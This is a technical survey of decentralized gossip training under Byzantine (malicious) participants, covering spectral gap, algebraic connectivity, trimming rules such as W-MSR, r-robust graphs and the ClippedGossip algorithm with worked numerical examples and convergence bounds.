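# Network connectivity and robustness to malicious participants in decentralized training

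## Gossip averaging, malicious nodes and the measures of connectivity

Decentralized training fits one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, holds its own copy of the model's parameters, trains it on its own data and exchanges parameters with a few other nodes, its neighbours. The communication graph has a point for each node and an edge between each pair of neighbours. When every node follows the rules, the copies converge to one model that reflects all the nodes' data. A broken or hostile node can send false parameters instead, and how far the damage spreads depends a good deal on the shape of the graph.

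Adding edges to a network spreads honest information faster, but edges to malicious nodes also spread false information. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) recommends adding random edges to make a network with malicious nodes more robust. This seems plausible, but whether it holds depends on quantities that need careful definition.

### Training without a server

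Most distributed training uses a server, which collects every node's gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest as the parameters change), combines the gradients and sends back an updated model. The server is a bottleneck because its message load in each step grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In a peer-to-peer network, even the busiest node exchanges messages only with its neighbours, and on a ring it has two. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made this comparison and found that their decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralized ones on networks with low bandwidth or high latency. On a fast network, the methods ran at similar speeds. A server is also a single point of failure, and some devices, such as those in a sensor network, can only reach others close by (He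 and colleagues).

In the method of Lian and colleagues every node repeats the same round. It draws some of its own data and computes a gradient, replaces its parameters by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', and then moves the result a small step against the gradient. The averaging part is gossip averaging. In symbols, node i updates its parameters xᵢ by

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j. It is zero unless j is a neighbour of i, or i itself. The table of all these weights, W, is the mixing matrix. Its entries are never negative, each row sums to 1, and the weights are mutual (Wᵢⱼ = Wⱼᵢ). Because they are mutual, a round of gossip leaves the average over all nodes exactly where it was.

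For example, four nodes A, B, C and D form a ring, and each holds a single number rather than a whole model. Each node gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. A starts at 108 and the others at 0, so the average is 27.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.5 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 31.2 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 10.4 |
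| 3 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 3.5 |

Disagreement here is the square root of the summed squared deviations from 27, and each round cuts it to a third. In real training, each node learns from different data, so gradient steps keep pushing the copies apart and the speed of gossip matters throughout.

Some server-free methods average without a fixed graph. *Moshpit SGD* (2021) averages within groups of nodes that change over time, and its speed depends on the number of groups and participants.

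### The spectral gap and algebraic connectivity

On the ring of four, one round removes two thirds of the disagreement. That fraction is the spectral gap, γ. He and colleagues define it by the inequality

‖Wx − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − x̄‖,

which must hold for every possible set of starting values x with average x̄. A disconnected graph has γ = 0, since two separate pieces never come to agree, and γ = 1 means agreement after one round. To compute γ one looks at the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which W stretches or shrinks certain special patterns of values. Full agreement is such a pattern, with eigenvalue 1, and γ is 1 minus the largest of the other eigenvalues in absolute value.

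For a ring of n nodes with weights 1/3, the eigenvalues are 1/3 + (2/3)cos(2πk/n), for k from 0 to n − 1. With ten nodes, the largest eigenvalue below 1 is 0.873 and the most negative is −1/3, so γ is about 0.127 and disagreement halves in about five rounds. With a hundred nodes, γ is 0.0013 and halving takes more than five hundred rounds. In a complete graph, where every node is connected to every other and each weight is 1/n, all nodes hold the exact average after one round and γ is 1. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) gives the scaling of a closely related quantity, the rate at which squared disagreement shrinks. This rate falls like 1/n on a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and like 1/n² on a ring.

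Many papers write the same update in terms of differences:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)),

with a step size η and edge weights wᵢⱼ that need not sum to 1; often every edge simply has weight 1. The matrix behind this form is the Laplacian, L. Its diagonal holds the total edge weight at each node, and the entry for a pair of neighbours is −wᵢⱼ. The mixing matrix is then the identity matrix minus ηL. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0 and belongs to full agreement. The second-smallest, μ2, is the algebraic connectivity, which the Czech mathematician Miroslav Fiedler introduced in 1973, and it is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, state what it does for gossip without liars: as long as η is at most 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L, every round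 multiplies the bound on squared disagreement by 1 − ημ2.

| | Ring of 10 | Complete graph of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, one-step shrinkage | 0.127 | 1 |
| μ2, every edge of weight 1 | 0.382 | 10 |
| μ_max, every edge of weight 1 | 4 | 10 |
| μ2/μ_max | 0.095 | 1 |

The bottom row matters because the literature uses "spectral gap" for different quantities. He and colleagues use it for the one-step shrinkage, which is 0.127 for this ring. Gaucher and colleagues use it for the ratio μ2/μ_max, which is 0.095, although their appendix also mentions the other usage. The two measures agree on which graphs are worst and best, but a threshold from one paper must be converted before it can be applied to the other. Two older papers use the term for quantities that increase as mixing slows. *A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) uses it for the eigenvalue itself,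 0.873 here, and Lian and colleagues use it for the eigenvalue's square. It is best to reserve "spectral gap", with the symbol γ, for the one-step shrinkage.

Either version of the spectral gap describes only the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) illustrates this by taking the mixing matrix of a ring or a grid, keeping its two leading eigenvalues and setting all the others to a chosen value. The resulting matrices have the same gap but differ in how fast every other pattern of disagreement fades.

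The slowest pattern has a name too, the Fiedler vector, which is the eigenvector that belongs to μ2. One can find it by minimising

Σ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ²

over all assignments of numbers vᵢ to nodes that sum to zero, where the upper sum runs over the edges; the minimum is μ2. The ratio is small when neighbours mostly hold similar numbers, so the minimising vector stays nearly flat inside tightly knit groups and changes where few edges cross. Two triangles with a single edge between them show it. The Fiedler vector is proportional to 1, 1 and 0.56 on one triangle and to −0.56, −1 and −1 on the other, with the two middle values at the ends of the bridge. Splitting the nodes by sign recovers the triangles. On larger graphs the signs give a good approximation to the weakest cut, the division into two parts with the least connection between them, though not always the exact one. Disagreement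 between the two sides is what gossip takes longest to erase, and an attacker who wants to keep honest nodes apart would start there.

### What a malicious node may do

In the standard threat model, a malicious node (usually called Byzantine in the literature) may send any message, and different messages to different neighbours. Malicious nodes can collude, and He and colleagues also assume that they know the data, the algorithm and the current model of every honest node. Malicious nodes cannot directly change an honest node's parameters or tamper with messages between two honest neighbours. The usual analysis takes the graph as given, so it does not cover the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants.

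A malicious node can send different false values to different neighbours when it has a separate point-to-point link to each. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) studies networks in which all neighbours hear the same transmission, so a faulty node cannot contradict itself unnoticed. In control theory, "malicious" can refer to a narrower class of behaviour, which *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (2024) treats as a special case of Byzantine behaviour. A malicious node can also withhold messages. If honest nodes wait for every message before they update, one missing message stops them, so Gaucher and colleagues let nodes update once the missing messages carry little enough weight.

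Plain averaging has no defence at all. Suppose D in the ring of four turns malicious after round 3 and wants its neighbours at 1,000. A holds 28 and so does B, so D sends A the number 2,944, and A computes (28 + 28 + 2,944)/3 = 1,000. C holds 24, so D sends C 2,948 with the same result. One round later B, which has no edge to D, averages its own 26.7 with two values of 1,000 and lands at about 676. In general a malicious node j can put node i at any target z by sending

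(z − Σₖ Wᵢₖ xₖ)/Wᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers every k other than j. A smaller weight only means a larger lie. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves the corresponding fact for training with a server: no linear combination of the workers' messages withstands even one Byzantine worker. Any defence therefore needs a non-linear aggregation rule (the formula by which a node combines what it receives), such as clipping, which shortens messages that lie too far from the node's own parameters.

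### Why the number of malicious nodes says little

With a server, or on a complete graph with equal weights, every malicious node has the same influence on all the others, so the share of malicious nodes measures the danger. It does not on a sparse graph, where He et al. call the share irrelevant because a single malicious node with high-weight edges to all others can sway the whole network, while many malicious nodes have little effect if their edges to honest nodes have low weights.

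The weight that malicious neighbours hold in each honest neighbourhood matters instead. For an honest node i, this weight is the sum of Wᵢⱼ over its malicious neighbours j, and the malicious weight δ_max is the largest such sum over all honest nodes. In the Laplacian form, the same maximum is written b. If every edge has weight 1, b is the largest number of malicious neighbours of any honest node. In the ring of four with D malicious, δ_max is 1/3 and B's sum is zero.

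Honest nodes partly control the weights. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, neighbouring nodes i and j tell each other how many neighbours they have, dᵢ and dⱼ, and set Wᵢⱼ to 1/(max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1). A malicious node can under-report its number of neighbours to gain weight, but He and colleagues observe that it never gets more than 1/(dᵢ + 1) from node i.

To measure how well the honest nodes can reach one another, which malicious weight does not capture, one removes all malicious nodes and their edges. The remaining graph is the honest subgraph. He et al. give it its own mixing matrix, in which each honest node adds the weight of its malicious neighbours to its own self-weight, and they measure γ on that matrix. In the ring of four, the honest subgraph is the line A–B–C, and γ drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The honest nodes cannot calculate this value themselves because they do not know which nodes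 are malicious, so it is a tool for analysis.

A ring of ten nodes, two of them malicious, shows why both numbers are necessary. If the malicious nodes are adjacent, the honest subgraph is a line of eight nodes with γ of about 0.05. If they are opposite each other, the honest subgraph splits into two lines of four, γ is zero, and no algorithm can reliably bring the two halves into agreement. In both cases the malicious share is 20% and δ_max is 1/3. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) gives a similar example of a graph that cannot withstand two malicious nodes in general, but can at certain positions where no honest node has more than one of them as a neighbour.

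### Agreement, the honest average and a good model

The example with D also shows that agreement alone is a weak goal. If D keeps sending whatever values put A and C at 1,000, B follows them, and soon all three honest nodes agree on a number that D chose.

Researchers therefore look for agreement close to the honest nodes' starting values. Work in control theory has long required the agreed value to lie within the range of those values, as in *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus*. The natural extension to models with many parameters is to stay inside the smallest convex region that contains all honest starting points, but this requires too many nodes. Gaucher and colleagues cite a proof that step-by-step communication cannot achieve it with f malicious nodes and d parameters unless the network has at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, so one malicious node and a million parameters would require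 more than a million participants. They instead require honest nodes to end up strictly closer, in mean squared distance, to the average of their starting values. One round can achieve this even when many rounds do not. Each round reduces the disagreement, but malicious messages may also move the honest average a little further from where it started, and these shifts add up. The honest nodes can then finish in near-perfect agreement but further from their original average, in total, than they were at the start.

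Training adds another difficulty because honest nodes have different data. The usual measure of this data heterogeneity is ζ², a bound on the average squared distance between an honest node's gradient and the mean honest gradient. When ζ² is large, an honest node with unusual data looks much like a malicious one, and a rule that discards unusual messages also discards useful information. He et al. build an extreme case from two fully connected groups joined by a single edge, where one group holds only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. Neither group can learn to read all ten digits without accepting messages that look like outliers to its own members.

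Groups of nodes can each train a good model without agreeing on the same one, even when their data match. On the same kind of graph, He and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with identically distributed data and no malicious nodes. They tried two robust aggregation rules, the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all messages, and the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging. Under both rules, the averaged model within each group was more than 80% accurate. The model averaged over both groups was less than 30% accurate, because the groups had settled on different solutions and the midpoint between them was a poor model.

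## Conditions that count paths and neighbours

The oldest conditions for agreement among honest nodes count the routes between them. A graph's connectivity is the largest number r such that every two nodes have at least r paths between them that share no intermediate node. By Menger's theorem it is also the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects the graph. A ring has connectivity 2. (Algebraic connectivity, μ2, is a different measure.)

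Suppose f nodes are malicious and an honest node must learn the starting value of a distant honest node. If copies of the value travel along 2f + 1 separate paths, malicious nodes can alter at most f of them, so a majority vote gives the right answer. With only 2f paths, the vote can tie, with f false copies and f true ones. More generally, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, report that if connectivity is 2f or less, some group of f colluding nodes can prevent agreement on certain functions of the starting values, whatever algorithm the other nodes use. They also report that if connectivity is 2f + 1 or more, algorithms exist that overcome f malicious nodes, provided that each malicious node has to send the same value to all its neighbours.

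These algorithms typically require every node to know the whole graph. *Resilient Distributed Averaging* (Safi and Dibaji, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Five honest nodes form a ring, and a malicious sixth node in the middle has an edge to each of them. The connectivity is 3, which should be enough to tolerate one malicious node. The honest nodes relay one another's starting values and accept a relayed value once f + 1 = 2 neighbours report the same one. Node 1 sends its true value to its ring neighbours, nodes 2 and 5, which relay it to nodes 3 and 4 respectively. The middle node sends nodes 3 and 4 false values. Neither receives two matching reports, so both wait forever. With a map of the graph, node 3 could have compared the values arriving from node 1 by three separate routes and found that two of them matched.

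### Trimming extreme values

In a large network it is unrealistic to expect each node to know more than its own neighbourhood. The standard local rule is W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Each node holds a single number and prepares for up to F malicious neighbours. In Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, an honest node's round runs as follows:

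1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them together with its own.
2. Of the values above its own it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer. It treats the values below its own in the same way, starting from the lowest.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

For example, suppose a node with the value 10 and F = 1 receives 4, 9, 12, 13 and 1,000 from its neighbours. It drops 4 and 1,000 and, with equal weights, updates its value to (10 + 9 + 12 + 13)/4 = 11.

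A false value can survive this trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest nodes' current values. If a false value above the node's own survives, the node has dropped F others at least as high. At most F of these F + 1 values are false, so at least one honest neighbour has a value at least as high as the surviving false one. The same argument applies to false values below the node's own, so no honest node ever leaves the range of the honest starting values.

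Trimming also removes honest values, sometimes ones that a node needs. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (Shahrivar, Pirani and Sundaram, 2015) describes a graph of n nodes in four equal groups, V1 to V4. Every node in V1 has an edge to every node in V2, every node in V3 has an edge to every node in V4, and edges between V2 and V3 pair their nodes one to one. With n = 40, each group has ten nodes. Removing any nine nodes leaves the graph connected, but removing all of V2 cuts off V1, so the connectivity is 10, or n/4. Under the path-counting condition, that is enough to tolerate four malicious nodes.

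Now let V1 and V2 start at 0 and V3 and V4 at 100, with F = 1 and no malicious nodes. Each node in V2 receives ten zeros and a single 100, drops the 100 and stays at 0. Similarly, each node in V3 drops the single 0 it receives and stays at 100. The nodes in V1 and V4 receive only the value they already hold, so no node ever changes its value. Ten separate paths run between the two halves, but no node receives more than one value from the other half.

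### Robust graphs

In the example, no node has several neighbours on the other side. A set of nodes is r-reachable if at least one of its members has r or more neighbours outside the set. A graph is r-robust if, for every pair of disjoint non-empty sets of nodes, at least one of the two is r-reachable. The graph of 40 nodes is only 1-robust, because no node in V1 ∪ V2 or V3 ∪ V4 has more than one neighbour outside its own set.

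Every r-robust graph has connectivity of at least r, and each of its nodes has at least r neighbours. The reverse holds only for r = 1, where robust means connected. In a more extreme example than the four groups, Zhang and colleagues join two complete groups of n/2 nodes with one-to-one links. The resulting graph has connectivity n/2 but is only 1-robust.

The main theorem on W-MSR is that if each honest node has at most F malicious neighbours and the graph is (2F + 1)-robust, the honest nodes reach agreement within the range of their starting values. The total number of malicious nodes can be much larger than F as long as they are spread out.

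The core of the argument is short. Take the honest nodes that currently hold the highest honest value and those that hold the lowest. These two sets are disjoint, so one of them, say the top one, has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. At most F of those neighbours are malicious, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower values. The member drops at most F of the values below its own. At least one lower value therefore enters its average, and it moves down. (A full proof also has to show that the range shrinks all the way to zero.)

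*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) includes the result that for every F the rule fails on some 2F-robust graph, so 2F + 1 cannot be lowered in general. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and the rule may still work on some less robust graphs. An exact condition is known for an easier problem, in which at most F nodes in the whole network are malicious and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. For any two disjoint non-empty sets of nodes, either every node in one of the sets must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own set, or at least F + 1 nodes in the two sets together must. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) covers the proof that W-MSR needs this condition, and argues by constructing an attack for any graph that violates it.

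### Reduced graphs and their use in training

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, studied which graphs allow at least one rule of this type, in which a node computes its next value only from its current value and the latest messages. The rule must keep honest nodes' values within their range and work for any placement of up to f malicious nodes.

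Their condition applies to every way of splitting the nodes into a possibly malicious set F of at most f nodes, two non-empty sets L and R, and a remainder C. Some node in L must have at least f + 1 neighbours in C ∪ R, or some node in R must have at least f + 1 in C ∪ L. To see why, suppose that neither is true. Let the nodes in L start at 0, those in R at 100 and those in C in between, and let the malicious nodes send values below 0 to L and above 100 to R. A node in L then receives up to f values below its own and up to f above, and either group could be false. If the low values are false, the node must not go below 0, and if the high ones are false, it must not go above 0, so it has to stay at 0. The nodes in R are stuck at 100 for the same reason.

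The network therefore needs more than 3f nodes, and each node needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours. A complete graph of ten nodes shows how this condition differs from r-robustness. The graph is 5-robust, the maximum for ten nodes, so the W-MSR theorem covers two malicious nodes. But trimmed averaging on this graph withstands three, because 10 is more than 3 × 3.

In a second report under the same title, Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) put the condition in a form that later work on machine learning adopted. It uses reduced graphs, which are formed by deleting the malicious nodes and all their edges, then letting each honest node ignore up to f more of its incoming links. A graph usually has many reduced graphs. Links in them have a direction, since A may ignore B while B still listens to A. The condition requires every reduced graph to have exactly one source component, a group whose members can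 all reach one another and that no outsider can reach. Information from this group reaches every other node in the reduced graph. If there were two such groups, each could keep its own value forever. The condition also implies that the source component has at least f + 1 nodes, so it outnumbers the malicious nodes.

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) brought this condition to decentralized training. Its algorithm, Byzantine-resilient distributed coordinate descent, updates one model parameter at a time. For each parameter, a node drops the f highest and the f lowest of its neighbours' values, averages the rest with its own and takes a step against its local gradient. Unlike in W-MSR, the node drops f values from each end regardless of its own value. Handling parameters separately avoids a requirement of earlier methods for whole vectors, which needed neighbourhoods that grew with the number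 of parameters.

It is also slow when a single component of the gradient takes a lot of computation, as in deep neural networks. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) therefore trims every parameter in the same round and then takes an ordinary gradient step. The graph condition is unchanged.

For both algorithms, Yang and Bajwa prove that honest nodes agree and, given enough data, approach the best possible model. The proofs require convex loss functions (strongly convex ones for BRIDGE), whose only minimum is the global one. They also require all nodes to draw their data from the same distribution. This matters because each one-parameter problem in ByRDiE ends at the minimum of a weighted average of the honest nodes' losses, and nobody controls the weights, which depend on which messages the nodes happen to trim. If the nodes' data differ, the weights determine whose data the model fits. If the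 data are similar, the losses are nearly the same function, so the weights hardly affect where the minimum lies. They then affect only the effective sample size, which lies between the number of samples at one node and the total across all honest nodes.

### The link to μ2

Edge expansion links these conditions to eigenvalues. Each set S of at most half the nodes has a ratio of the number of edges leaving S to the number of nodes in S. The graph's edge expansion, h, is the smallest of these ratios. In what follows, every edge has weight 1.

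If h is greater than r − 1, the graph is r-robust. Shahrivar and colleagues prove this by taking any two disjoint non-empty sets of nodes. At least one of the sets, S, contains no more than half the nodes in the graph, so more than (r − 1)|S| edges leave it. Some node in S must then have at least r neighbours outside S.

Next, h is at least μ2/2. Recall that μ2 is the minimum of a ratio over all assignments of numbers to nodes that sum to zero. Give each node in S the number 1 − |S|/n and every other node −|S|/n. These numbers sum to zero, and their squares sum to |S|(n − |S|)/n. Only edges that leave S contribute to the upper part of the ratio, and each contributes 1. Writing e(S) for the number of these edges, one gets

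μ2 ≤ e(S) · n / (|S|(n − |S|)) ≤ 2e(S)/|S|,

where the last step uses the fact that S has at most half the nodes. Since this is true of every such S, μ2 ≤ 2h.

Together, the two facts imply that **the graph is r-robust if μ2 > 2(r − 1)**. W-MSR needs r = 2F + 1, so μ2 > 4F is enough. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (Negash and Choi, 2020) uses this threshold to control a group of drones, which adjust their positions to keep μ2 high while they fly in formation.

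The converse is false, because a graph can be robust enough and still fail the test. In the graph of four groups, suppose each node in V2 has three partners in V3 instead of one, and each node in V3 has three in V2. With 40 nodes, this graph is 3-robust, which is enough for F = 1. But its μ2 is only 2.56, and passing the test requires more than 4.

| Graph | Connectivity | Largest r for which it is r-robust | μ2 | Largest r that μ2 guarantees |
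|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Complete graph of 10 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Four groups of 10, one partner each | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Four groups of 10, three partners each | 10 | 3 | 2.56 | 2 |

So a large μ2 rules out the bottleneck that connectivity misses, but a graph with a small μ2 may still be robust. The test is especially hard for sparse graphs to pass. Applied to a single node, the inequality above shows that μ2 > 4F requires every node to have at least 4F neighbours, while the necessary condition of Vaidya and colleagues requires 2f + 1.

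In this test μ2 belongs to the whole communication graph, malicious nodes included, so a network designer can calculate it without knowing who is malicious. It also gives a lower bound on the μ2 of the honest subgraph. Take the Fiedler vector of the honest subgraph and assign zero to every malicious node. The edges to malicious nodes then raise the ratio by at most the malicious weight b. Hence

μ2(honest subgraph) ≥ μ2(whole graph) − b.

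If the whole graph has μ2 > 4F and b is at most F, the honest subgraph has μ2 > 3F. Without a limit on b, a high μ2 for the whole graph does not guarantee anything about the honest subgraph, because the edges that produce it may all lead to malicious nodes.

### How useful the conditions are

Robustness is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. Showing that a graph fails is easy once two suitable sets are found, but no efficient general method is known for showing that none exist. Safi and Dibaji count the steps in an exhaustive check of a related property, strong robustness, and their formula gives more than 400 trillion steps for 40 nodes. Whether the reduced-graph condition can be checked efficiently is also an open problem. In their experiments, Yang and Bajwa rely on the rule of thumb that random graphs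 often satisfy this condition if every node has more than 2f neighbours.

The μ2 test is faster, but *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) describes such lower bounds as too loose for many graphs. An alternative is to build a graph whose robustness is known from the start, as *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) does.

A more serious limitation for training is that the theorems guarantee agreement only on a value within an interval set by the honest starting values, not on their average. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) adopts the same goal. Suppose five honest nodes form a complete graph, with four starting at 0, one at 100, and F = 1. The graph is 3-robust, so the theorem applies. The four nodes at 0 drop the fifth node's value every round and stay at 0. The fifth drops one of the zeros and averages the other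 three with its own value, moving to 25, then 6.25, and eventually to 0. All five agree on 0 although the average was 20 and there was no attacker. In training, the fifth node could be the only one with pictures of a rare disease, and its contribution could be lost in the same way.

Recovering the exact average is more demanding. Safi and Dibaji do it by having nodes relay all the original values and apply the rule that failed in their ring example. This works if the graph is strongly (2f + 1)-robust, meaning that every non-empty set of nodes either is (2f + 1)-reachable or contains a node that receives messages directly from every node outside the set. Each node also has to store a value for every other node. This takes little memory for temperature readings, but for neural networks each node would have to store every other node's model.

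The conditions are also strict because they must hold wherever malicious nodes might be, not just where they are. He and colleagues use their graph of two groups joined by a single edge, this time with one malicious node inside a group, away from that edge. The honest subgraph is connected, and honest values could cross the edge in both directions. But in one of the reduced graphs, the nodes at the two ends of the edge ignore each other, which leaves two source components. A similar failure occurs when these nodes run W-MSR with F = 1, because each drops the only value it receives from the other group whenever that value lies outside its own group's range.

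The two end nodes could safely trust each other in this placement, but neither can tell whether the malicious node is at the other end. Yang and Bajwa acknowledge that their assumption guards against the worst placement and imposes strict requirements on the graph, and they think that rules which screen messages locally cannot avoid this. They seem right about any guarantee that has to cover every placement, but guarding against the worst one makes the condition a poor measure of the danger in a particular network.

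He and colleagues raise two further objections: such conditions cannot easily take edge weights into account, and they give no guarantee for a finite number of rounds. The first is true of r-robustness, which treats a neighbour with weight 0.01 the same as one with weight 0.5. The second needs qualification, because Yang and Bajwa prove a rate of agreement for ByRDiE. However, the constants in that rate depend on the number of reduced graphs. In a complete graph of ten nodes with one malicious, each of the nine honest nodes can ignore one of its eight honest neighbours or none, which gives 9⁹, or about 387 million, reduced graphs. The proven bound on disagreement then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 17^(−3.5 billion) every 3.5 billion rounds. Real networks of this kind reach agreement far sooner, so counting reduced graphs gives no usable estimate of how long agreement takes.

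## The spectral-gap condition and the clipping of messages

He et al. set a condition on the spectral gap γ of the honest subgraph and the malicious weight δ_max, rather than on the number of paths or neighbours. The condition applies to their algorithm, ClippedGossip, in which honest nodes clip messages that differ greatly from their own models instead of discarding them.

### The clipped update

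Each honest node i has a clipping radius τᵢ. When it receives a neighbour's parameters xⱼ, it looks at the difference xⱼ − xᵢ. If the difference is longer than τᵢ, the node shortens it to length τᵢ and keeps its direction. It then averages with the usual weights:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) + clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ)), where clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z.

In the ring of four, A and B held 28, and the malicious node D moved A to 1,000 by sending it the number 2,944. With a clipping radius of 4, A treats D's number as 32 and moves only to (28 + 28 + 32)/3, or about 29.3. A larger number from D would have the same effect. In general, the malicious neighbours of node i can move it by at most δᵢτᵢ per round, where δᵢ is their total weight and τᵢ is the clipping radius.

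Clipping also shortens honest messages, but it doesn't discard them. In the earlier example, a complete graph of five honest nodes had four starting at 0 and one at 100, and trimming led all five to 0. With clipping at a radius of 10 and equal weights, each of the four treats the 100 as 10 and moves to 2, while the fifth treats each 0 as 90 and moves to 92. The average is still 20, and the gap has narrowed from 100 to 90. After nine rounds the four are at 18 and the fifth is at 28. The gap now equals the radius, so clipping no longer changes any message, and in the tenth round all five reach the correct average of 20.

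This works because two honest neighbours with the same radius shorten the difference between them by the same factor, so their moves are equal and opposite. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) includes a general form of the argument for a related method. A clipped step between honest nodes is ordinary gossip with lower weights on some edges. If every difference between honest nodes keeps at least a fraction c_min of its length, the spectral gap is at least c_min times its original value. Discarding a message sets the edge's weight to zero, which can disconnect the graph.

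The clipping radius must not be zero. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) points out that a radius of zero would cut off all communication between nodes, and each node's model would then do poorly on other nodes' data.

A fixed radius causes a different problem. Suppose a malicious sixth node joins the five, again with equal weights and a radius of 10. It can push every honest node by 10/6, or about 1.7, in the same direction every round, even long after they agree. The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest nodes approach agreement. Gaucher and colleagues show formally that no constant radius satisfies their definition of a robust rule.

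### How much one round achieves

To measure the damage, He and colleagues compare each round with a harmless one in which every malicious neighbour of node i simply returns xᵢ. The matrix for this harmless round is the mixing matrix of the honest subgraph:

W̃ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ for i ≠ j, and W̃ᵢᵢ = Wᵢᵢ + δᵢ.

For the ring of four with D malicious, this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
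| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All rows and columns sum to 1, so the harmless round preserves the honest average.

A real round of ClippedGossip differs from the harmless one in two ways. Malicious messages move node i by up to δᵢτᵢ, and clipping removes part of the honest messages. Shortening a difference of length a to τ loses a − τ, which is never more than a²/τ. If Sᵢ is the weighted sum of squared distances to honest neighbours, Σ Wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², the loss from clipping them is therefore at most Sᵢ/τᵢ. A small radius limits the malicious part and a large radius limits the loss. The best compromise is

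τᵢ = √(Sᵢ/δᵢ),

where each part is at most √(δᵢSᵢ).

Let ρ be the root-mean-square distance of the honest nodes from their average. He and colleagues prove that after one round with this radius, their distance from the old average is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ_max) ρ.

The term 1 − γ is the fraction of the disagreement that would remain after gossip on the honest subgraph alone. The term c√δ_max covers both kinds of damage, and in the proof c is √32, about 5.7. Without malicious nodes, the bound reduces to the one for ordinary gossip. If the honest nodes already agree, ρ and the clipping radius are zero, so malicious nodes cannot push them apart.

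Because of the square root, a malicious weight of only 1% adds 0.57 to the factor. The factor is below 1 only if γ is greater than c√δ_max, which means that δ_max must be less than γ²/32. When γ is smaller than that, the bound allows disagreement to grow. The honest nodes may still come to agree, but the theorem no longer rules out an attack that keeps them from agreeing. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because He and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes a large error on some weakly connected network.

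The honest average may also move by up to c√δ_max ρ in a round. Adding up these shifts over all rounds gives a total of at most

ρ₀ · c√δ_max / (γ − c√δ_max),

where ρ₀ is the distance at the start. To guarantee that the average ends up less than ρ₀ from where it began, δ_max must be below γ²/128, a quarter of the limit for a single round.

### The guarantee for training

In training, each honest node keeps a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, and moves its parameters in the opposite direction before the clipped averaging. Momentum smooths out the noise from computing gradients on small samples of data. Without it, malicious nodes could hide small, consistent pushes in that noise.

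He and colleagues prove that if δ_max is of order γ² or smaller, the average squared gradient at the mean honest model falls towards a residual of order

δ_max ζ²/γ²,

where ζ² is the data heterogeneity. The proof requires gradients that change smoothly but does not require convex losses or identical data, as Yang and Bajwa's results do. The disagreement among honest nodes also falls to zero, in proportion to 1/T after T rounds.

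A rough calculation explains the residual. With a step size η, differences in data push the honest models apart by about ηζ per round, while gossip removes a fraction γ of their disagreement. The two effects balance when the disagreement is about ηζ/γ. Malicious nodes can shift the average by about √δ_max times this amount, which has the same effect as a gradient error of √δ_max ζ/γ. The residual is the square of that error, δ_max ζ²/γ², so it quadruples when γ is halved and halves when δ_max is halved.

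The constants are very large. The proof requires δ_max to be at most γ²/10,240, and the full residual is 32,000 δ_max ζ²/γ², or about 3.1ζ² at the highest permitted δ_max. If every honest node's gradient always stays within ζ of the mean gradient, a node that trains alone until its own gradient is zero will have a squared mean gradient of at most ζ². This is better than the 3.1ζ² guaranteed for cooperation. The guarantee is better than training alone only when δ_max is below γ²/32,000.

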